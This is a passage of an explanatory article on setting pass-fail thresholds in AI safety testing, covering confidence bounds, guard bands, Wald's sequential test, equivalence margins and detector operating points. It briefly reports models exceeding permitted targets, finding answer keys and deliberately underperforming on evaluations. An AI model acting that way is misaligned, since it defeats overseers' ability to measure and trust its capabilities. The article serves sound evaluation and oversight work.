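# Pass-fail criteria in AI safety testing: fixing thresholds in advance, setting tolerances, and the risk of moving them after the results

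## What a pass-fail criterion must fix in advance

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model that produces a score. A pass-fail criterion is the complete rule for turning that score into a verdict to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. It specifies what the testers measure and under which conditions, the value at which the verdict changes (the threshold), how they allow for chance, and what follows from each verdict. A criterion is pre-specified if it is recorded before anyone has seen the results it applies to, and post hoc if it is chosen or changed afterwards.

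Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, meaning harmful things a model could do or help a person do. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes one for biological weapons. Domain experts wrote questions about five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to releasing it, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate how much help a determined attacker could get from the model.

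Other evaluations measure behaviour, meaning what a model does in a given situation. A simple example is the rate of harmful answers, which testers can measure by sending the model a thousand requests it should refuse and counting the harmful replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship, reports a more elaborate test. Testers gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often each one went beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%.

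Few people would argue about a result of 48% or 0%, but at 2% or 5% the verdict depends on a limit. Somebody has to set that limit, because a model is either released or it isn't. The same choice comes up before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to move from there to the public.

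### Where the practice came from

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the developer Anthropic published the first one that September. In such a policy, a company names in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without extra protection, tests its models for them, and commits to adding the protection or stopping. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Companies keep revising these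 policies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds in scores

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is typical. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

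No test can directly show whether a model has reached a capability threshold described in words, so developers also pick indicator thresholds, which are test scores that stand in for the described level. OpenAI calls them "indicative thresholds" and sets them beforehand, as levels of performance which suggest that a model *may* have reached the capability threshold. The word "may" is warranted because the link between the score and the described level is weak.

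At the worded end, the terms are loose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a phrase like "meaningfully increases their ability to cause severe harm" needs a precise quantity before anyone can apply it, along with a list of the weapons that count. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects similar complaints from other researchers, who found that reasonable observers could differ over OpenAI's earlier wording, "meaningfully improved assistance". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many policies leave open whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert, which can change the answer completely. It also objects to policies that compare a new model with existing AI systems. If the comparison group improves every year, the amount of danger that counts as normal rises with it.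 (OpenAI's fixed reference point of 2021 avoids this particular problem.)

The tests are proxies for real-world risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model that gets 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably get about 60% on more questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. Developers' written policies have done little to close this gap between tests and real risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gave Anthropic's policy 25% for putting its thresholds in numbers. One threshold, on how fast AI research accelerates, was fairly precise, but Anthropic had not said how it would measure the acceleration.

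One common remedy is a safety buffer. The developer sets the pass mark low enough that a passing model should still be some distance short of the capability threshold, measured in months or computing power. This works only if weaker warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee of that, since one improvement could produce both at once.

### Rule-out evaluations and the two wrong verdicts

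Most testing for dangerous capabilities aims to reassure. In a rule-out evaluation, testers try to show that a model lacks an ability, so a low score supports release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways to do this in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The cheapest is to show that the new model scores below an older one already judged safe. Testers can also show that the model fails at a step where experts think novices get stuck, such as laboratory technique. The most expensive way is to have novices act out a large part of the threat scenario, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they get.

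A verdict can clear a system that is actually on the unacceptable side of the threshold (a false pass) or stop one that is actually acceptable (a false fail).

Rule-out evaluations are especially prone to false passes, because a low score can mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart's example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In the first published result, the model exploited 5% of one class of memory bug. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding (the surrounding program of tools and prompts), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Under a rule that cleared any model scoring below 50%, the first team would have passed it.

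Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. OpenAI's framework also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, yet it allows the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, to conclude that a model lacks High capability when its scores stay below the indicator thresholds. That inference is sound to the extent that testers can get more out of the model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, but they think current evaluations fall well short of that standard.

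A test can also produce a false fail. For example, a model might cross the indicator threshold by reciting textbook virology but be no use to a beginner working in a lab. The developer would then have delayed or restricted a useful product unnecessarily. For a given test, lowering the indicator threshold reduces false passes but increases false fails. OpenAI addresses this by following up doubtful scores with slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out the harm) and laboratory studies.

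### Why the test conditions belong in the rule

A threshold means little unless testers also specify the conditions under which they compare a score with it. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of general capability rather than safety, in which a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

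The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds the model its task and passes its moves back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. If a safety rule had required extra safeguards at 80%, the same model would have needed them under one harness but not the other.

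Specifying the reasoning effort would not have been enough either, because more effort did not always produce a higher score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, double its low-effort score. In the Provider Adapter harness, every setting scored at least 96.7%, and the best result came at "high", not "max". A rule meant to measure a model's best performance therefore has to take the highest score over a stated list of settings.

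Readers made this mistake with a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the two numbers came from different harnesses, and TNW admitted that it had printed the comparison itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered for Sol, the older model, by describing the effect of letting it keep its reasoning and compress its history.

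Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the second to see what a model does with the features designed for it. The second seems more suitable for a rule-out evaluation, because an attacker will use whatever works. But evaluators have to choose the harness before they see the scores. Otherwise, anyone who prefers one verdict can pick the harness that gives it.

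### From a vague rule to a complete one

Two reviewers who apply the rule "the model must rarely answer harmful requests" to the same model and the same records can disagree about whether it passes. In an invented example, both count 12 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, but only one of them considers that rare.

A pass-fail rule must specify the test conditions as well as a threshold, such as complying with under 1% of harmful requests. Two reviewers applying that threshold can still disagree if one uses blunt requests, which the model nearly always refuses, and the other uses disguised ones, so the rule must name a test set and its version. They can also disagree if one tests the model with the product's safety filters on and the other with them off. The rule must therefore also name the exact model version, its filters and tools, and how hard testers try to get past its refusals.

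Some replies open with a refusal and then give half the recipe. Only a written grading guide and a named grader can settle whether such a reply counts as harmful. The number of attempts per request also matters, because a model's answers to the same request vary. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request in 1% of attempts, ten attempts will produce at least one about 10% of the time, so a rate per attempt and a rate per request are very different measures.

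The criterion must specify how to count invalid runs, because that choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 requests time out and three others draw harmful replies. The failure rate is 0.3% if the reviewer drops the timeouts and 3.3% if the reviewer counts them as failures. Cheating needs a separate rule, especially in capability tests, where a model might find the answer key and score too high, or underperform on purpose and score too low. For deliberate underperformance, OpenAI prescribes either a testing method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the true score.

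The authors still have to allow for luck, say what a failure leads to, and decide who may set the verdict aside. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A rule that is silent on this point has an override anyway, which belongs to whoever happens to be in charge that week. The finished version might look like this:

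| Part of the criterion | Wording in the finished rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of harmful requests that draw at least one harmful reply |
| Test set | 1,000 requests, version 1.2, unseen by the model's developers |
| Model and conditions | The exact version due for release, filters on, no tools; each request goes in plainly and in four fixed disguises |
| Scorer | A named grading program with a written guide; two people judge the cases it marks as unclear, and a split counts as harmful |
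| Number of runs | One reply to each of the five wordings |
| Invalid runs and cheating | Repeat a crashed run up to three times, then count it as harmful; if the model trained on the requests, the test is void |
| Threshold and statistical rule | The limit is 1%; the model passes with four or fewer failed requests |
| Consequence | Pass: release may go ahead. Fail: no release until a changed model passes on fresh requests |
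| Override | Only the safety board, in writing, with the original verdict published alongside |

The pass mark is four failures rather than nine to make passing by chance unlikely. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would have four or fewer failures only about 3% of the time.

The two reviewers should now reach the same verdict from the same records, which is close to an official standard. Pistillo cites UK government guidance that calls for thresholds specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the same. But if 1% is too lax, or the disguises are weak, the reviewers will agree on a false pass.

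### Binding rules or judgement

People who work on these policies disagree about how binding a rule like the one in the table should be. One camp wants to set the numbers first and let them determine the verdict. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) calls for everyone to agree on clear thresholds while designing the test, so that nobody debates them during the evaluation. The argument for this is mostly about incentives. The people reading the results usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and a phrase like "meaningful assistance" leaves them room to decide, sincerely, that it doesn't apply yet. If the threshold is a number on record, the company can still release the model despite it, but others can see that it did.

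Critics of binding numerical thresholds argue that a number is only as good as the proxy behind it. Tests break in ways their designers did not foresee, and some of the best evidence about a test's quality arrives with its results. OpenAI's framework therefore bases the decision on both indicator scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Microsoft, in a policy quoted by METR, prefers qualitative thresholds because they stay flexible while the science is young. Judgement does not always favour the developer. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* reports that, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, the company decided in September that the model did meet the qualitative threshold, which brought stricter safeguards.

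A threshold can also be numerical without being binding. xAI's policy is among the most quantitative, yet it describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but also says that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

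Much of this dispute is about facts. Binding rules are justified only if people who can move a criterion after seeing the results tend to move it towards the verdict they want, and if fixing it beforehand prevents this without causing worse errors. Relying on judgement is justified only if informed evaluators who look at all the evidence make fewer wrong calls than a formula applied to a weak proxy.

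## How a noisy score becomes pass, fail or undecided

The pass mark in the table above is well below the 1% limit because a test only estimates a model's true failure rate, which is the rate across all prompts of that kind. Another equally fair sample of prompts could give a different count. A criterion therefore needs a statistical rule for how far below the limit a score must be for the model to pass.

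The naive rule passes a model whenever its observed failure rate is below the threshold, with no allowance for noise. If a chatbot must answer fewer than 5% of harmful requests and is tested on 400 prompts, it passes with 19 failures or fewer. A chatbot whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would pass 47% of the time, according to the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count when every prompt has the same independent chance of failing. One with a true rate of 6%, which is over the limit, would still pass about one time in six.

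### The confidence-bound rule

The usual fix is to compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. For k failures in n prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

P(k or fewer failures in n prompts, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

If the model's true failure rate were above the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of producing so few failures. The model passes if this bound is below the threshold.

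A model with 14 failures in 400 has a failure rate of 3.5%, which is below the 5% limit, but it doesn't pass because the upper bound is 5.4%. The upper bound is 5.1% for 13 failures and 4.8% for 12, so the rule allows at most 12. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% now passes only 3.6% of the time.

Good models pay for this protection. A model with a true rate of 3% is well inside the limit, but it will have 12 or fewer failures only 58% of the time. Larger samples help, as the same calculation shows for three sizes of test:

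| Prompts | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% | At 4% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 (3.0%) | 4% | 19% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 4% | 41% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 83 (4.2%) | 4% | 66% | over 99% |

The third column barely changes because the rule holds false passes at the limit to 5% or less whatever the sample size. Extra prompts mostly reduce false fails, which gives the developer, who wants to release, a reason to pay for a bigger test. Models closer to the limit need far more prompts, roughly four times as many each time the distance between the true rate and the threshold halves. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same bound to software agents trained by trial and error, also finds that the testing budget grows rapidly as the failure rate approaches the threshold.

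If a test finds no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of n clean results, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, lists the exact counts: 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. By the same rule, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) implies, certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs.

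A check that finds no errors can pass without showing that the error rate is zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reported no false positives in a check of 20 components. The check passed because the upper limit on the false-positive rate, 13.9%, was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper warned that this did not mean the evaluator had no false positives.

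Small tests that allow no failures are also hard to pass. Fifty-nine prompts without a failure would satisfy the 5% limit, but a model with a true failure rate of 3% would achieve that only 17% of the time.

### Guard bands and who bears the risk

Factories and laboratories faced this problem long before AI developers did. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, which an international committee on measurement wrote and the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It separates the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The interval between the two limits is called the guard band.

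If the two limits coincide, the guide calls the rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". This is the naive rule again, and the guide gives the same warning that the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50% near the limit. Producer and customer may still agree to use it if the measurement is precise enough. In one example from the testing of measuring instruments, the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) can be at most a third of the maximum permitted error.

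Under guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit lies inside the tolerance limit, and the gap between them is called the guard band. A widely used default is a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed, the probability of accepting a bad item is then at most 2.3%. The confidence-bound rule works in much the same way. For the chatbot, it puts a guard band two percentage points wide below the 5% limit.

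Guarded rejection puts the band on the other side of the limit. The guide's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

Guarded rejection would hold the chatbot back only if the *lower* confidence bound on its failure rate exceeded 5%, which takes at least 28 failures in 400. A model with a true failure rate of 6% would be released about 77% of the time under this rule, compared with less than 1% under guarded acceptance. A band below the threshold therefore puts most of the risk on the developer, whose products may be delayed or restricted, while a band above it shifts the risk to the public. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, and statistics seem unable to settle it.

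*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI for safety-related uses, shows how to plan for both possible errors: passing a system that should fail and failing one that should pass. A system passes only if its observed failure rate is below the limit minus a margin. The testers also state the failure rate they expect, for instance half the limit, and how often they would accept each error. These figures determine the sample size.

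The share of passed models that are unacceptable depends on which models are tested, as well as on the risk of passing a borderline one, as OIML explains for factories. If a process rarely produces items near the limit, few will be wrongly passed or failed. A 5% risk of passing a borderline model therefore does not mean that 5% of passed models are unacceptable.

### The undecided zone and Wald's sequential test

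Using both bounds leaves some results undecided. (The lower bound comes from the same family as the upper one; *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) writes it as a quantile of the beta distribution.) With 400 prompts, 12 or fewer failures show that the chatbot is under the limit and 28 or more show that it is over, but 13 to 27 show neither. A complete criterion has to specify how to handle an undecided result, such as by counting it as a fail, releasing the model with restrictions, or requiring more testing.

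Abraham Wald, a statistician working in the 1940s, built "more testing" into the rule. In his sequential probability ratio test, evaluators choose an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, here 3% and 5%. After each prompt they compute how much more probable the results so far would be at 5% than at 3%. A failure multiplies this ratio by 5/3, and a safe reply multiplies it by 0.95/0.97. They stop when the ratio crosses one of two limits:

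- pass if the ratio is at or below a/(1 − b)
- fail if the ratio is at or above (1 − a)/b

The accepted chance of passing a system that has the unacceptable rate is a, and the accepted chance of failing a system that has the acceptable rate is b. If both are 5%, the limits are 1/19 and 19. Testing continues between these limits.

After 400 prompts, the chatbot would pass with 10 failures or fewer, fail with 22 or more, and otherwise get another prompt. A model with no failures would pass after 142 prompts. On Wald's approximations, a model that fails 3% of the time needs about 540 prompts on average and one that fails 5% of the time needs about 460, while a test with a fixed number of prompts and the same error rates needs about 1,000. The saving is smaller for a model that fails 4% of the time, which needs about 800 on average. A single run can also go on much longer than the average, so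 evaluators need a maximum number of prompts and a verdict for tests that reach it.

The savings depend on using limits designed for checking the results more than once. Suppose the chatbot's developer applies the ordinary bound after 400 prompts and, if the model doesn't pass, adds 600 more and applies it again. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% then has two chances to pass by luck, which raises its total chance of passing to about 7%, above the 5% maximum that the rule is meant to guarantee. More checks would raise it further.

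Bounds that remain valid no matter how often testers check the results avoid the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes one for the chance that a deployed system fails in a way its testers have never seen. The paper tests the bound on 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each, drawn from a collection of 4,961 sessions for which the true answer was known. Such bounds are wider than ordinary ones, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* estimates that its version increases the required sample size by only a small factor.

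*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. It recommends stopping an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, because a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions, not on the stopping rule. Unlike Wald's method, this does not by itself limit how often unacceptable models pass. The paper also warns that its method can fail if evaluators choose later questions based on earlier answers, or if the model changes during the test.

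### Comparing a new model with an old one

Many release decisions depend on whether an update has made the model less safe. Finding no statistically significant difference between the two versions does not show that they are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model leaves its performance almost intact, committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

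An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluators fix a margin m, measure the difference D (the new model's failure rate minus the old one's), and calculate its standard error SE. They declare equivalence only if both of these hold:

(D + m)/SE > 1.645 and (D − m)/SE < −1.645

One test rules out that the new model's rate is lower by m or more, and the other rules out that it is higher by m or more. Statisticians call the pair "two one-sided tests", or TOST. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives an equivalent form in which the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −m and +m.

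In safety testing, a much better new model is not a problem, so a non-inferiority test keeps only the second condition, which rearranges to D + 1.645 × SE < m.

Suppose the old model fails 30 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 35 of a different 1,000. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.79 and an upper bound of 1.8. The new model passes if the margin is 2 points but not if it is 1. With the same failure rates on 400 prompts per model, the upper bound on the difference would be 2.6 points, and the new model would not pass at either margin.

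The verdict depends heavily on the margin m, so the choice of m needs a justification, ideally in terms of harm. For example, if a service receives a million harmful requests a year, and experts estimate that one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, each extra percentage point of harmful answers means 10,000 more of them and ten more injuries a year. Someone still has to decide how many injuries would be tolerable, and the margin should be based on that decision. A developer who sees an upper bound of 1.8 and then chooses a margin of 2 has based it on the model's result instead.

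Published studies choose their margins for different reasons. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a large study, used ±2 points, judged to be the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compared exam questions written by AI with real ones, used 0.2 standard deviations because researchers conventionally regard smaller differences as trivial, and because a margin of 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. That seems reasonable for exam questions, but in a safety test it would mean basing the amount of extra harm to accept partly on the testing budget.

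*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies what happens when the AI model that grades outputs is updated, did not fix a margin in advance. It therefore reported the smallest margin each result would have satisfied and called these figures "exclusion bounds" rather than findings of equivalence.

A fixed margin in percentage points can also mislead when failures are rare. A 2-point increase is a small change to a failure rate of 30%, but it triples a rate of 1%. Small losses can also add up if each release is compared only with the last. With a 2-point margin, five updates that each add one point to the failure rate could all pass, leaving the product five points worse. Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline prevents this.

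### AILuminate's grades as a tolerance band

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a safety benchmark with a tolerance band of this relative kind. *AILuminate* (2025) tests chatbots on hazards such as violent crime and suicide, and counts the replies that break its assessment standard. The benchmark compares this share with that of a reference model. According to MLCommons, the reference combines the two best performers among open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference broke the standard in 2% of its replies, the published scale would work out as follows:

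| Grade | Violating replies, relative to the reference | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |

MLCommons' website still lists the main safety benchmark as version 1.0, along with a draft version 0.5 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). But in a press release, MLCommons (2025) called the February 2025 update that added French version 1.1.

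The official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language. If the prompts were independent, sampling error at the 3% boundary would be about ±0.3 points, which is small compared with the two-point width of the "Good" band. But systems also get a grade for each of twelve hazards. With about 1,000 prompts per hazard, the error would be about ±1.1 points, an interval about as wide as the band, so a hazard grade near a boundary could easily change on a retest.

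"Good" means competitive with the reference, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports MLCommons' warning that the grades are not an absolute measure of safety. If a better reference had a violation rate of 1% instead of 2%, a model at 2% would drop from Good to Fair without changing. The grades also apply to ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good", but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

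MLCommons fixes several of the conditions that a complete criterion needs. Developers who advertise a result must give the benchmark version, label results from retired versions as obsolete, and keep the system's prompt, weights and safety features as they were in the test. But MLCommons doesn't tie its grades to release decisions, so the scale becomes a pass-fail criterion only when a buyer or regulator requires a particular grade.

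### Combining several tests

A model usually faces many tests, and the rule for combining their results matters as much as the rule for each test. For example, a model might face ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model and a 5% chance of failing an acceptable one.

If the model must pass all ten tests, a model that is unacceptable on one of them passes at most 5% of the time, but an acceptable model passes only 60% of the time. If passing any one test is enough, an acceptable model almost always passes, but a model that is unacceptable on all ten has a 40% chance of passing too.

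Requiring a model to pass every test is cautious, but the requirement can be almost impossible to meet. Suppose the chatbot test used 400 prompts in each of ten categories of harm, and the model's true rate was 3% in each. The model would pass all ten about 0.4% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per category it would do so 53% of the time, and with 2,000 about 98%. A developer held to the 400-prompt version could fairly complain, and would soon look for exceptions.

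These figures all assume independence, which is often wrong. Two safety filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated. If the same disguise fools both, they could miss the full 10%. The general limits, which *R-BED* recommends using unless testers have demonstrated independence, are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

A criterion that limits one kind of error may also need a test for the opposite error. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) studied rules for deciding when an AI agent has finished its task, and measured how often the agent stopped unsafely. An agent that never stops would have no unsafe stops but would be useless, so the study reported needless continuation separately.

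### Why 400 prompts may not be 400 tests

The binomial calculations treat each prompt as independent, but real test sets often contain near-copies, such as one request presented in ten different ways. If the model refuses the first, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth copy adds little information.

The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of prompts per family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. The result is the effective sample size. For 40 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 210 independent ones. The pass mark for the 5% limit would fall from 3% to about 2.4%. This correction is approximate, and modelling the clustering directly gives a better bound.

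Test designers can inflate the number of test cases without meaning to mislead anyone. *AILuminate* lists using attack tactics or small rewordings to multiply prompts as a possible failure, and suggests reporting the number of original prompts. *When May an Agent Stop?* followed the same principle in its main significance test, reducing 288 test cases to the 36 tasks they came from.

Repeated runs raise a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sends a model the same prompt many times and treats each reply as a separate trial. This is a sensible way to estimate how often the model fails on that prompt, but even a thousand replies are little evidence of how often it fails on other prompts.

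### What a clean red-team result can prove

How much should a test with no failures change anyone's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers with a formula. It compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is an unacceptable p, or that it is an acceptable rate r × p. A clean result on n prompts is less likely under the first, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is

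[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the new odds. To bring the ratio down to a target τ (tau), evaluators need approximately

n ≥ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

If a false pass is L times as bad as a false fail, and the prior odds that the system is unacceptable are O, then the target is τ = 1/(L × O). With even prior odds and L = 100, the test must reduce those odds by a factor of 100 for the system to pass. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable rate (r = 0.5), that takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

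Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms, but that no practical benchmark is large enough for very rare ones. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, cuts the odds more than tenfold when the rate in question is 1%. If the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts, the assumed maximum, cannot halve the odds.

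The algebra is sound and, as Kaur acknowledges, elementary, but the inputs are more open to dispute. The value of r is a choice, the relevant harm rates are mostly unmeasured, and the 100,000 ceiling is an assumption about budgets. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has already exceeded that ceiling, using about 700,000 samples and a pre-specified procedure for ruling out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 0.003%. That guarantee depends on the search catching every kind that appears at least ten times.

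The formula also assumes independent trials, a fixed grading rule, and test prompts that resemble real use. On the last point, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real queries. A clean benchmark result therefore can't by itself place a limit on harm in deployment; that requires further argument connecting the two. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

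Skilled red-teaming can provide the same evidence with fewer trials. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable ninefold, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts would give when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure is much weaker evidence. A hundred prompts within a campaign still count as one trial, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the last. Testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability to estimate the 90% figure, which will be too high if the model under test deliberately underperforms.

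For harms at rates around 1%, evaluators can fix a binding threshold in advance and expect a test of reasonable size to show whether a system meets it. For the rarest and worst harms, Kaur wants developers to declare beforehand that a clean benchmark result cannot certify safety, and to name the other evidence they will rely on. People will have to judge that evidence, but they can still commit in advance to what it must include.

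## Choosing an operating point on ROC and precision-recall curves

The calculations above assume that the harmful replies are already known. When there are thousands of replies to grade, a detector usually makes that decision. A detector is a program that gives each item a score, with a higher score meaning stronger suspicion. Examples include AI graders, which score a model's replies during an evaluation, filters, which score users' requests after release, and deception detectors, which score how likely it is that a model is lying. Somebody has to choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm. This cut-off is the detector's operating point, and it determines how many real cases the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises.

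A grader's operating point alone can determine whether a chatbot passes. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a chatbot that gives 1,000 harmless replies will appear to have about ten failures, more than the four that the finished rule in the first section allows.

Instructions also set an operating point for detectors that answer only yes or no. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study of filters for cyberattack requests, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried nine versions of the prompt that asks a language model whether a request is an attack. Changing the wording traded false alarms against misses, and no version beat the original on both.

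### From a table of scores to two curves

Suppose a filter scores ten requests, four of them harmful. Each row below gives the filter's rates if the cut-off is that row's score, so the filter flags that request and every request above it.

| Score | Request | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Harmful | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | Harmful | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | Harmless | 50% | 17% | 67% |
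| 0.70 | Harmful | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.60 | Harmless | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.50 | Harmless | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | Harmful | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.30 | Harmless | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.20 | Harmless | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.10 | Harmless | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

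The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, with one point for each row of the table. It starts at the bottom left, where the filter flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the start. The precision-recall curve plots precision (the last column) against recall (the third).

The precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, the share of harmful requests among everything the filter sees, but the ROC curve does not. If there were 60 harmless requests instead of six, with the same spread of scores, the ROC curve would stay the same. At a cut-off of 0.70, though, the filter would raise ten false alarms instead of one, and its precision would drop from 75% to 23%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product where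 harmful requests are rare.

### What the area under the curve hides

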